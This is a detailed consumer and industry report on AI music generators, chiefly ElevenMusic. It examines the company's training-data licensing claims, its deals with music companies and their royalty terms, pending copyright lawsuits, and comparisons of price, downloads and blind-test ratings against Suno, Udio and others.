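YouTube accepts AI songs, though it has just cut what it pays for those made entirely by AI. It separately requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated content that could mislead viewers, and its examples have included synthetic music. A vlogger with an ElevenMusic song in the background can switch on the disclosure when uploading the video. A vlogger on ElevenMusic's free plan still has to include the credit it requires, because YouTube's AI label doesn't show which tool made the song.

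### Five examples

The table applies these rules as they stood in early December 2026. The copyright column covers only the United States.

| Song and use | Permission | Copyright | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog song, made from keywords on a free ElevenMusic account, in a YouTube travel video | Yes, with a credit | Probably none | Write "Made with ElevenMusic" in the description and disclose the AI music to YouTube |
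| The dog song with the user's own lyrics, made on ElevenMusic Pro, released on Spotify | Yes | The lyrics | Choose a distributor that accepts AI music, declare the AI vocals and instruments, and keep the drafts |
| The same song, but made on a free account before the user subscribed to Pro | Unclear | The lyrics | Ask ElevenLabs before releasing it, or make a new version on Pro |
| A fan's drum and bass remix of another artist's folk song, released on Spotify | No, on any plan | Probably none in the fan's changes | Leave it on ElevenMusic, or get stems and written permission from the singer for a conventional remix |
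| A jingle for a bakery with 12 employees, made from a prompt | Online adverts on ElevenCreative's Business plan; television and radio only on Enterprise Music | Probably none | Buy the right plan first, and don't expect to stop competitors from copying the jingle |

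## Checking the claim that the model is licensed

Billboard reports that ElevenLabs called ElevenMusic "fully licensed" in its April relaunch press release, and PYMNTS reports that the company says it has trained its music model on cleared content from the start. The claim matters to musicians who wonder whether their songs are in the training data, and to distributors and advertisers who want to avoid music that could lead to lawsuits.

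Several music companies have confirmed that they license songs to ElevenLabs for training, which supports much of the claim. It is harder to check that the model is "fully" licensed, meaning that every training recording came with permission. A list of partners can't prove this, since a single unlicensed dataset would make the claim false. ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have published a list of works for any version of the model, and its list of partners is incomplete. Billboard reported that when the first version came out, Mati Staniszewski, the chief executive, said the company was also working with partners "that aren't mentioned in the release".

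Anyone testing the claim can ask the same questions about each deal:

- Who gave permission, and did they control both the master and the publishing rights?
- Which songs does the deal cover?
- Does it cover training, output or both?
- Which products can use the result?
- How long does the permission last?
- Who gets paid, and how?

Permission for training lets a developer copy songs to adjust the model. A company can have this without having permission for output, which lets users make something recognisably based on a particular song, such as a remix.

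### SourceAudio and Landr

SourceAudio runs a platform where film, television and advert producers find music to license. On 22 July 2025, SourceAudio (2025) announced that it had become ElevenLabs' preferred music licensing partner and would offer the company millions of "pre-cleared" songs for AI training. The platform hosts music from more than 4,000 catalogues. Digital Music News' *ElevenLabs Comes Out Swinging With an AI Music Generator* put the total at 14 million tracks but said it was unclear whether every track was usable.

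In this business, "pre-cleared" usually means that a buyer can get the master and publishing rights from one place, which avoids the problem of songs with several owners. But an owner who agreed to a track's use in films hasn't necessarily agreed to AI training. The important number is therefore how many tracks have a training licence, and it doesn't appear to be public.

SourceAudio pays rightsholders for training licences either up front or over the length of the licence, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *SourceAudio Establishes the First Scalable, Fully Cleared AI Music Dataset Licensing Marketplace*. The rightsholder may not be the composer, because production music companies often buy all the rights from composers. A composer's work could therefore be in the training data under a valid licence without the composer being asked or paid.

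Landr sells music production tools and distributes songs to streaming services. Billboard reported in August 2025 that ElevenLabs had signed a deal with Landr, but gave no terms. Landr's licensing programme, Fair Trade AI, gives some idea of what its artists might receive, though Billboard didn't say whether the ElevenLabs deal is part of it. Artists have to opt in to the programme, and more than 30,000 had done so by July 2026, according to AudioTechnology's *Next Phase for Fair AI* (2026).

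LANDR originally promised these artists 20% of the proceeds "generated by the tools trained on their music". In July 2026, Sound On Sound's *LANDR expand Fair Trade AI programme* reported that the share had risen from 20% to 25%, but described it as a share of LANDR's net licensing revenue, which could be a much smaller sum. If an AI tool earned $1 million and its developer paid LANDR $100,000 for training data, artists would get $200,000 under the first description and at most $25,000 under the second. Split equally among 30,000 artists, $25,000 is 83 cents each. LANDR planned its first payments for July 2026, almost a year after Billboard reported the ElevenLabs deal.

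### Merlin and Kobalt

ElevenLabs announced its deals with Merlin and Kobalt on the day it released the model, 5 August 2025. More is public about Kobalt's terms than about any other deal, because reporters obtained the company's messages to its songwriters. Billboard and Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’* reported these terms:

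- Songwriters have to opt in.
- The licence is worldwide and lasts two years.
- Kobalt must control all of the song's mechanical rights, which cover copying the composition, and Merlin must have cleared the recording.
- Songwriters share a royalty pool.
- Publishers and record companies each get about half of the royalties.
- If a record company negotiates better terms, Kobalt automatically gets them too.

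The equal split gives Kobalt's side about twice the share that publishers usually get from streaming. Publishers typically get about 25% of streaming royalties and owners of recordings about 75%, according to Music Business Worldwide. A source at a publisher justified the equal split by saying that publishers supply the lyrics and composition while labels supply the recording. The US rules that limit publishers' bargaining over streaming rates don't apply to AI training, so Kobalt could negotiate freely.

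The last term is called a most-favoured-nation clause. Music Business Worldwide pointed out that the clause might discourage large record companies from signing with ElevenLabs, because they usually expect a bigger share than publishers.

The rule about who controls a song keeps the first group of songs small, but Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert, told songwriters that the rule would loosen. Kobalt songs would also become eligible if another of ElevenLabs' licensed partners represented the recording. The later deal with Believe may therefore have made more Kobalt songs available, although neither company has said so.

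Merlin represents about 30,000 independent labels and distributors. A source told Billboard that Merlin's deal has safeguards and a pay structure similar to Kobalt's. All of Merlin's deals are opt-in, but its members are companies, so an artist's say in opting in may depend on their contract with the label.

### How the training royalty pool works

Kobalt told songwriters they would get a share of the pool based on how many of their works ElevenLabs used in training, relative to everyone else's. Billboard's source said the calculation also gives more weight to popular songs, using figures from other digital platforms, but wouldn't say which figures.

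The simplest version of this calculation multiplies each writer's number of songs by a popularity weight:

**writer's share = (songs × weight) ÷ total of songs × weight for all writers**

Suppose two writers share a pool of $9,000. All the numbers here are invented.

| Writer | Songs | Weight | Songs × weight | Share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | One third | $3,000 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 20 | Two thirds | $6,000 |

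Writer B supplied a fifth as many songs as Writer A but earns twice as much. B earns $3,000 per song and A earns $300. Kobalt may also deduct its commission before paying either of them.

Each writer's share shrinks as ElevenLabs adds more music. If other writers contribute 970 songs with a weight of 1 each, the total rises from 30 to 1,000. Writer A's payment falls to $90 and writer B's to $180, unless the pool grows too. Kobalt's writers would need to know whether production music and Believe's recordings count towards the same total.

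This pool pays for training and is separate from the royalties people can earn by publishing songs on ElevenMusic. Under the reported formula, a writer's payment doesn't depend on how much the model draws on their songs.

Some other companies try to pay musicians according to how much their songs influenced the output. STIM, the Swedish collecting society, uses software from the start-up Sureel to estimate how much a training song affected a particular output, according to *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*. The soundtrack generator Beatoven.ai pays artists when it uses their data to generate music, according to Attack Magazine's *Does Ethical AI Exist?*. This seems fairer than counting songs, which is cruder, if the estimates are accurate. But musicians have no easy way to check the estimates, and a song count is much easier to verify.

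Weighting by popularity is also debatable. Hits cost more to license in any market, so their owners would probably refuse a flat rate. But a model may learn just as much about pedal steel from an obscure recording as from a famous one.

### Safeguards on what the model produces

Kobalt told its writers that the model's output would contain no lyrics, song titles or names of artists, songwriters, publishers or labels. Taken literally, this would rule out singing, so Kobalt presumably meant lyrics from existing songs. It also promised "no identifiable soundalikes" and said that watermarking and fingerprinting would help monitor how people use the music. A watermark is a signal hidden in the audio that shows where it came from. A fingerprint is a compact description of a recording that software can compare with others.

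Hubert also told writers that an outside company, chosen jointly with ElevenLabs, would detect and block copyrighted material in the output. This is a stronger protection than the bans on artists' names in prompts, because a user can describe a song without naming it. But fingerprinting, like song-recognition apps, can miss a copied tune. Kobalt's message, as reported, includes no threshold for how similar a song must be to count as a soundalike.

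These safeguards don't show that the training data was licensed, because a developer could train on unlicensed music and block every recognisable copy. A familiar chorus in the output wouldn't show that the data was unlicensed either, since a fully licensed model could produce one by accident.

### Believe, TuneCore and Ditto

Believe confirmed its licensing agreement with ElevenLabs on 30 April 2026, the day after the relaunch. Its subsidiary TuneCore gives the most detailed public description of the agreement. It tells artists that ElevenLabs gets "licensed use of recordings for model training" and that participating catalogues receive compensation, but it doesn't give a rate. TuneCore also says there is "no attributable consumer-facing activation today".

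The deal lets ElevenLabs train the model on TuneCore artists' recordings, but it doesn't currently let fans find those artists' songs in an ElevenLabs product and remix them under the artists' names. TuneCore says its deal with Udio, by contrast, covers both training and AI-generated versions of artists' music.

Consent also works differently for training and for remixes. TuneCore says on a help page that artists who join its AI programme allow the use of eligible music in training generally. If a partner wants to make something associated with a particular artist, such as a remix or an imitation of their voice, the artist gets 20 days to review the plan before TuneCore shares the music. TuneCore lists a separate opt-out switch for Udio but none for ElevenLabs, so an artist who objects only to ElevenLabs may have to leave the whole programme.

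Some of Believe's other artists may have given permission in their contracts. Believe's October 2025 distribution agreement lets it license music to "research, train, develop and test" generative models, according to AI Musicpreneur's *Top 5 AI Music News* (2026), which summarises a Billboard investigation. It's unclear whether ElevenLabs has received any music this way.

Ditto, a smaller distributor, also lists ElevenLabs as a partner, alongside Meta and Udio. Its undated help page, *AI music licensing program*, says artists must opt in and own all the rights to their recordings. The page doesn't mention publishing rights, which matter if an artist has a co-writer or has recorded a cover.

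Ditto also warns that opting out doesn't undo past training, so a model that a partner has already trained on an artist's music may stay in use. TuneCore says only that it will tell partners to stop using the music in future. If Kobalt's two-year term began in August 2025, it ends in August 2027, and the reports don't say whether ElevenLabs could then keep selling a model trained on Kobalt's songs.

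### Universal's separate platform

Universal Music Group, the world's largest music company, signed a multi-year agreement with ElevenLabs in September 2026. It covers music licensing and joint development of new products, starting with a platform where fans can make remixes, mashups and new interpretations of songs. The companies also promise "personalized vocal experiences", which could mean anything from a song that includes the fan's name to one in an artist's voice.

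In *Universal Music Group is collaborating with ElevenLabs*, Tate (2026) described the platform as limited to artists who want to participate. Many hit songs have writers signed to different publishers, so Universal's permission may not be enough even when its own artist agrees.

ElevenLabs and Universal say the platform will be "distinct and offered separately" from ElevenMusic and the music API. They didn't mention adding Universal's songs to Music v2.5, which came out the next day. ElevenLabs must have done most of the work on v2.5 before the announcement, so any improvement in it probably didn't come from Universal's catalogue.

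The separation may also have a commercial advantage. If Universal negotiated better terms than Kobalt for the same use, Kobalt's most-favoured-nation clause could require ElevenLabs to give Kobalt the same terms. A different product under a different licence might avoid this, though neither company has given that as a reason.

The platform had no name or release date when the companies announced it, according to ArtistDirect, and ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have launched it by early December. The title of Angelo (2026), *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, is therefore misleading.

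The table shows what is public about each deal.

| Partner | Announced or reported | Permission | Who agrees | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SourceAudio | July 2025 | Training | Catalogue owners | Up front or over the licence term |
| Landr | August 2025 | Training, probably | Artists, if the deal is part of Fair Trade AI | 25% of net licensing revenue, if it is |
| Merlin | August 2025 | Training | Member labels and distributors | Similar to Kobalt's |
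| Kobalt | August 2025 | Training, for two years | Songwriters | A pool weighted by songs and popularity |
| Believe and TuneCore | April 2026 | Training | Artists who join TuneCore's programme; others may depend on their contracts | Unspecified compensation |
| Ditto | Unknown | Training | Artists | A share of licensing revenue, at an unknown rate |
| Universal | September 2026 | Remixes and other fan versions on a separate platform | Participating artists and songwriters | "Fairly compensated" |

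### Which songs trained which version?

The deals with Merlin and Kobalt were the best-known evidence in 2025 for ElevenLabs' claim that its model was licensed, but the model it released that August apparently didn't use their music. A source told Billboard that a later model, Eleven Music Pro, would be trained on songs from Merlin and Kobalt and released within weeks or months. Music Business Worldwide understood that the August model used production music. ElevenLabs' press release also separated the two, saying that the company had developed the August model with "a range of partners" and had "in addition" reached agreements with Merlin and Kobalt.

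The first model could still have been fully licensed. SourceAudio alone offered millions of tracks, many of them production music. But it announced the partnership only 14 days before ElevenLabs released the model, which would be very little time to collect the music, train a model and test it. ElevenLabs may have received the music earlier, since companies often announce deals after work has begun, or it may have relied mainly on the partners it didn't name.

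It isn't clear what happened to Eleven Music Pro, a model unrelated to the $9.99 ElevenMusic Pro subscription. Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals* described it as the next model, planned for the coming months. But the next major version, in May 2026, was called Music v2. ElevenLabs may have changed the name or dropped the plan for a separate premium model.

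ElevenLabs said it trained v2 exclusively on licensed data, according to Pulse 2.0's *ElevenLabs Introduces Music v2 With Advanced Genre Switching*. The Decoder reported that some of the data came through Believe. ElevenLabs is vaguer in its own announcement, where it says the release "builds on growing alignment across the music industry", including its work with Believe, and that it built the model with artists, labels and publishers. Those statements don't identify whose music is in the training data. Believe confirmed its deal only 26 days before v2 came out, so the timing raises the same question as SourceAudio's.

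A Kobalt songwriter who opted in can't tell from public statements whether their songs were used to train v2, v2.5 or neither. The simplest evidence would be a payment from the pool, but that might not identify the version unless Kobalt's payment statement lists it.

ElevenLabs could answer most of these questions without revealing trade secrets by naming the main sources of training data for each version and saying whether that data includes songs that users made or uploaded. The second point has become important because developers can also train models on their customers' data. Axios reported that Suno trained its newest models on licensed music from Warner and on user data.

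### Does songwriters' permission cover an app for fans?

Kobalt told its writers in 2025 that the model would help power a production music library and was "not meant to replace traditional uses" of their songs. ElevenMusic now offers charts, playlists and mood stations of AI songs. Streaming is a traditional use of recorded music, and time spent listening to ElevenMusic could replace time spent listening to Kobalt writers' songs on Spotify.

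The contract isn't public, so it's unclear whether the permission covers a consumer app like ElevenMusic, but there are good reasons to think it might. Kobalt's message described the "basic concept" and gave examples rather than a complete list of permitted uses. ElevenLabs said at the time that people could use the music for nearly any application. The permission may also apply to the model itself rather than to particular products, in which case ElevenLabs could build a consumer app on it without asking again.

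But a contract can give legal permission without the writers' informed consent, which an opt-in system needs to work. A writer who was happy to help make background music for corporate videos might have refused to help build a streaming service. If the contract covers both, Kobalt's summary left out something that many writers would have wanted to know.

The size of the conflict also depends on what ElevenMusic becomes. In the Universal announcement, ElevenLabs described ElevenMusic as an app for "generating and editing original songs" and didn't mention streaming or remixing. If it becomes mainly a songwriting tool and fans use Universal's platform instead, it will be closer to what Kobalt's writers were told about.

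It's also unclear whether writers are paid for the new use. Billboard wrote in April that it didn't know whether the relaunch would affect the payment structure. The pool might include a share of ElevenMusic subscriptions, or only money from the business products that Kobalt described. If it includes only the business money, writers would earn nothing from ElevenMusic, the product most likely to compete with them.

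A writer who has opted in could ask Kobalt whether the licence names particular products, whether ElevenMusic's revenue goes into the pool, and whether they can leave before the two years are up.

### What rightsholders and critics mean by "licensed"

In Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*, Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, explains why the company would block songs from unlicensed generators. He thinks AI music platforms "need to be properly licensed" and must pay artists fairly for training. Believe considers ElevenLabs properly licensed, but whether it pays artists fairly is hard to judge while the rates are secret.

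A company's licensing status can change quickly, so "licensed" describes a version of a model rather than the company. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* reports that Believe was blocking Suno in April but later signed a deal with it, and will now distribute songs made with Suno's new licensed model. ElevenLabs' 2026 deal with Believe doesn't make a song created with the 2025 version of ElevenLabs' model any better licensed.

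In August 2026 the publisher Round Hill Music sued Suno and Anthropic, and cited ElevenLabs among other companies as evidence of a working market for training licences, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill’s Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*. This helps Round Hill argue that the defendants could have paid for licences. It doesn't show that Round Hill has inspected ElevenLabs' training data, and no court has tested Round Hill's allegations.

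In *ElevenLabs and the new logic of licensed AI music*, Kerr credits ElevenLabs with licensing first when others "launched first and litigated later", but says the framework built on Merlin and Kobalt isn't comprehensive. In Angelo's view, agreements like Universal's turn AI companies from lawsuit targets into paying customers, which is why music companies like them even when individual musicians don't.

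In *Guilt-free AI?*, McEvoy (2026) is warier of the whole trend and notes that words such as "ethics" and "transparency" now fill the industry's press releases. The law firm Venable (2026) expects artists to demand to know whether a company used their work, under which licence and with what limits on later uses. Most artists can't yet answer any of these questions from ElevenLabs' public statements.

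Licensing also doesn't answer every objection to AI music. A model trained entirely with permission can still flood a market with cheap background music, and the composers who lose work may not be the ones paid for training. Supporters can fairly reply that a licensed model at least gives some musicians income and a choice, which an unlicensed one doesn't. But a musician may accept that the model is licensed and still not want to use it.

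### Lawsuits and outside checks

There doesn't appear to be a widely reported lawsuit over the music ElevenLabs used for training, but more developers are facing such claims. A group of independent artists led by the songwriter David Woulard sued Google in March 2026 over its Lyria 3 music generator, after filing three similar cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026). Searching court records for ElevenLabs' name would give a business more certainty than relying on the lack of headlines.

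In Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed on 11 May under Illinois' biometric data law, the plaintiffs accuse ElevenLabs of training on people's voices without consent. They also cite a 2024 lawsuit in which two voice actors challenged the origin of the company's synthetic voices "Bella" and "Adam". These allegations concern speech and don't show that ElevenLabs trained on unlicensed songs, but they give people a reason to want more than the company's word about consent.

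Fairly Trained, a non-profit, certifies AI companies that get permission for their training data. ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have announced such a certificate, or an independent audit, for its music model. Believe's detection software can't verify the licensing claim, because it identifies which generator made a song, not which songs the generator was trained on.

Disclosure laws may help a little. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary can be very general. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)*, for example, describes the source for its speech models as publicly available audio files on the open internet. ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have published a summary for its music model. The European Union also requires summaries, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of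 Training Content* applies to general-purpose models, and a model that makes only music may not count as one.

An auditor could test the claim without publishing the whole training list. The auditor would pick recordings at random from the list and ask ElevenLabs for the licences covering each one's composition and sound recording, including the dates and permitted uses. If 1% of the recordings had no valid licence, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The test would work only if the list was complete, so the auditor would also need ElevenLabs' records of what it fed into the model.

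## Choosing between ElevenMusic, Suno, Udio and other generators

ElevenMusic lets people download far more of their songs than its main rivals, Suno and Udio, do, but listeners in blind tests usually prefer Suno's sound. Udio has blocked downloads for more than a year. None of the three yet offers a general way to rework famous songs with the artists' permission, which is probably what many fans want most.

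Music Business Worldwide noted in April that ElevenLabs had licences when it entered the market. Suno and Udio launched without any, and the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both in 2024. Suno has since settled with Warner, and Udio with Universal and Warner. Both services have made it harder for users to take songs elsewhere.

### Suno

Suno released its current models on 9 September 2026. The standard model is v6. According to Axios, Suno also offers v6-wild, which gives less predictable results, and v6-mini, a faster model for free users. Users can describe an edit in plain words, such as changing a single lyric, and can start a song from text, audio, images or video. Like ElevenLabs, Suno blocks prompts that ask for a song in the likeness of a known artist.

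Suno retired all its older models when v6 came out. It had agreed to this in its November 2025 settlement with Warner, according to Constantin's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026). Axios reported that v6 used licensed Warner music at launch and that Suno was adding music from BMG and participating Believe and TuneCore artists.

Suno says more than 100 million people have used it and more than 2 million pay for it. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, gave the same subscriber figure in a staff memo quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*. Kyncl was promoting Warner's deal with Suno, but Warner's artists and songwriters get a share of the revenue from those subscribers, so Warner has a reason to check the number. The figure also fits Suno's annual recurring revenue, which passed $300 million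 in February. For 2 million subscribers, that is about $12.50 each a month, between the prices of Suno's two paid plans.

It isn't clear how much of Warner's share will reach musicians. In June the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal over money from their settlements with AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

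Suno's Pro plan costs $10 a month, or $8 if billed yearly, and its Premier plan costs $30, or $24 if billed yearly, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Pro includes 2,500 credits a month and Premier 10,000. In October, *¿Cuánto cuesta Suno en 2026?* (Blanco, 2026) reported that free accounts get 50 credits a day. Suno makes two versions of a song each time and has usually charged 10 credits for the pair. At that rate, a free user can make ten songs a day, twice ElevenMusic's June limit, and a Pro subscriber can make 500 a month, compared with 400 on ElevenMusic.

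The bigger difference is in downloads. Suno's paying users had no limit until 3 September, when the company capped Pro at 20 songs a month and Premier at 60. It also sells extra downloads, according to Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio, the company's production software.

Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* says free users get up to seven downloads in total, for personal use only. This limit may apply only to older accounts. Mubert's *Suno Download Limits*, citing Suno's help centre in mid-October, says accounts opened since 3 September get only occasional trial downloads. Mubert is a rival music generator, so it benefits from making Suno's limits look strict.

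Suno says the caps make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". The caps also apply to songs made before September. The company's FAQ offers only cancellation instructions to subscribers who had already paid for a year of unlimited downloads.

### Udio

Udio users can make songs and play them there, but can't download them. Udio dropped downloads as part of its settlements with record companies. When it settled with Universal Music Group in October 2025, Universal announced that users could keep using the existing product, with their creations "controlled within a walled garden", until a new service replaced it.

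Udio and Universal planned to launch the new subscription service in 2026. It would let people customise, stream and share music inside a "licensed and protected environment", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. Warner settled with Udio a month after Universal did. Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform* reported that users would be able to make remixes, covers and new songs with artists' voices.

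That service doesn't appear to have launched by early December 2026. In September, ArtistDirect said Universal was still developing it with Udio, and Kyncl listed Udio in his memo among the partners that had yet to launch anything.

Meanwhile, Udio chose BuyDRM in July to add digital rights management, the kind of copy protection that film streaming services use, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). This makes it harder to save a copy of a stream, though anyone can still record the sound as it plays. Udio would have less reason to pay for this if it expected to bring downloads back soon, so users probably shouldn't wait for them.

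### The lawsuits that remain

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno in a federal court in Boston. Their first case, from June 2024, now covers 560 recordings. On 18 September 2026 they filed a second suit over 60,202 more recordings, after the judge said those recordings belonged in a parallel case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). PayAuthors is a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

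US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful. For 60,202 works, that is $45 million to $9 billion. The top figure is more than Suno's June valuation of $5.4 billion, but the total could be lower because the court could count all the songs on an album as one work, and Suno may win.

Suno admits that it trained its models on millions of recordings and downloaded audio from YouTube with a program called YT-DLP, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Its main defence is fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It also accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights to limit competition.

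No US court has decided whether Suno's training was fair use. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that the deadline for motions that could settle the first case is 22 June 2027, so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year. Suno wants the newer case to wait for it. Besides fair use, the court may consider:

- whether the labels can object that AI songs reduce the market for their music, even when no AI song copies a particular recording
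- whether YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code that hides the addresses of its audio files, is the kind of protection that US law forbids people to bypass

The cipher question could hurt Suno even if the judge finds the training fair, because bypassing a protection can itself be illegal.

The labels also object to the new models, arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, says the company trained v6 from scratch and used no data from Universal or Sony. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) adds that the "user data" in v6's training consists of records of which version of a song people preferred, not their uploads. But Suno also says v6 builds on what it learned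 from its earlier models.

On 31 July a Munich court ruled against Suno and in favour of GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) calls the ruling a landmark. It doesn't bind American judges, and German law has no general fair use defence. Songwriters' societies in Denmark and Canada also have cases pending. In the United States, the publisher Round Hill says its damages could reach $1 billion, and the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists accuse Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses.

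Udio's settlements didn't include Sony. In July, Sony sued Udio again, claiming it had infringed 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks*. Sony filed the new suit after a judge refused to let it expand its original case, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

The labels' settlements don't cover independent musicians either. On 4 December the electronic artist Zachary Bishop, who performs as Zanther, sued Udio's parent company over four songs. *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping* (Boles, 2026) describes the main evidence. In August 2025 Bishop entered the prompt "Song in the style of Zanther", and he says about 30 seconds of the result substantially reproduced the chorus of a 2024 Zanther song. If the court agrees, Udio will have difficulty explaining the match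 as coincidence, because Bishop isn't famous and the prompt contained no lyrics.

The lawsuits matter to most users because they can lead a service to change its rules or shut down. Suno gave its subscribers 24 days' notice of the download caps. It is safer for users of any of these services to download the songs they care about while they can.

### Google, Spotify, Klay and Stability AI

People who already use Google's Gemini chatbot can make music there with its Lyria 3.5 model. The model has been available to all users worldwide, in the Gemini app and on the web, since 4 September, according to Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026). Users choose a genre, a short or longer track, and whether to include vocals. There are also templates for things like birthday songs. Google suggests using the results as ringtones or video soundtracks, so people can presumably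 save the files. It has a separate product for artists, Flow Music. In the announcement, Google didn't mention a community for publishing or remixing songs. The company faces its own lawsuit from independent artists over Lyria 3.

Spotify's planned remix feature doesn't appear to be available yet. In September, Kyncl also listed Klay and Stability AI among the partners still preparing ways for fans to remix music. Klay is a start-up that has licensing deals with Universal and Warner. Stability AI already has a music generator, Stable Audio, but it doesn't offer well-known songs to remix.

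### Which one sounds best?

The most useful public comparison is a blind test run by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that says it takes no payment from the companies it ranks. Evaluators hear two songs that different models made from the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.

The firm turns these votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings in chess. If it uses the usual Elo scale, the ratings predict how often listeners will prefer model A to model B:

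**A's share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))**

A 128-point lead, for example, means winning about 68% of the time. The table shows selected results for songs with vocals from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* on 3 November 2026. The last column is calculated with the formula.

| Place (of 13) | Model | Rating | Expected wins against Eleven Music v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
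| 1 | Suno v6 | 1144 | 68% |
| 2 | Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 66% |
| 3 | Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 62% |
| 5 | Google Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 55% |
| 7 | Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | – |
| 8 | Eleven Music v2 | 1002 | 48% |
| 10 | Eleven Music (the 2025 model) | 999 | 48% |

Each model had between 3,000 and 3,400 samples. If each vote counts as one sample for both models compared, there were about 20,800 votes. The ratings have a margin of error of ±18 points, so Suno's lead over ElevenLabs is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between v6 and v6-mini could be chance, so free Suno users may be getting songs as good as those paying subscribers get.

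ElevenLabs' three versions are also too close to rank with confidence. Listeners are expected to choose v2.5 over the 2025 model only about 52% of the time, so any improvement in songs with vocals has been small.

ElevenLabs did better with instrumental music. On 23 September, v2 ranked tenth of 16 models on Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, 48 points ahead of ElevenLabs' 2025 model. Mureka V9 and Suno V5.5 led, each more than 120 points above v2. The leaderboard used an older version of the test with votes from the public, and it didn't include v2.5 or Suno v6. The two rankings have different reference points, so their ratings aren't comparable.

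The test is fair in several ways. Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the firm adjusts every track to the same loudness, since people tend to prefer louder music, and counts only votes from evaluators it has vetted. But some of its rules make it less like what happens when someone uses ElevenMusic:

- Each model gets one attempt per prompt. ElevenMusic Pro returns up to four versions and Suno two, and users keep the best.
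- The models write their own lyrics, so weak words can cost a model votes even if it sings well. People who bring their own lyrics might rank the models differently. The ElevenMusic app also seems to use other companies' models to write lyrics, which the test may not reflect.
- Evaluators can vote after 10 seconds of each track, although most tracks last about three minutes. A vote may say little about whether the song holds together to the end.
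- Prompts that the public submits can't be longer than 200 characters, which leaves little room for the detailed descriptions that ElevenLabs recommends.

The test doesn't cover editing. Someone who spends an hour replacing weak sections in Composer may make a better song than Suno's first attempt, though Suno users can edit too. The test also doesn't check whether a song resembles an existing one, which matters to anyone planning a release. Udio isn't in the vocal ranking.

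The academic paper *Music Arena* (2025) describes a website that sends a visitor's prompt to two generators, records which result the visitor prefers, and publishes the votes. This is closer to real use, since the person judging the song is the one who asked for it. But according to the paper, generators accept different inputs. Some take lyrics from the user and others don't, so a like-for-like comparison isn't always possible.

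### What each service offers

The dates show when each fact was reported or took effect.

| | ElevenMusic | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Pro $9.99 a month (November 2026) | Pro $8–$10, Premier $24–$30 a month (August 2026) | Has paid plans; check current prices (December 2026) |
| Free allowance | 5 songs a day (June 2026) | 50 credits a day, probably 10 songs (October 2026) | Check before signing up (December 2026) |
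| Free downloads | 5 a day (September 2026) | Up to 7 ever, or occasional trials on newer accounts (October 2026) | None (since October 2025) |
| Paid downloads | 400 a month (September 2026) | Pro 20, Premier 60 a month (September 2026) | None (since October 2025) |
| Release on streaming services | Original songs, with Pro (October 2026) | Songs downloaded on a paid plan (September 2026) | Only songs exported on a paid plan before the freeze (October 2025) |
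| Remixing | Other users' songs, but remixes have to stay in the app (September 2026) | Other users' songs, unless the creator turns remixing off; more artists' songs planned (September 2026) | Other users' songs, with some exceptions (undated help page); known artists' songs planned (November 2025) |
| Earnings from plays in the app | With Pro, 11,000 streams and 50 followers (spring 2026) | Rightsholders share revenue; no general scheme for users announced (September 2026) | No general scheme for users announced (December 2026) |
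| Legal position | Says its model is fully licensed; no widely reported suit over training music (December 2026) | Licences from Warner, BMG and Believe; Universal and Sony still suing (October 2026) | Settled with Universal and Warner in 2025; Sony and Bishop suing (December 2026) |

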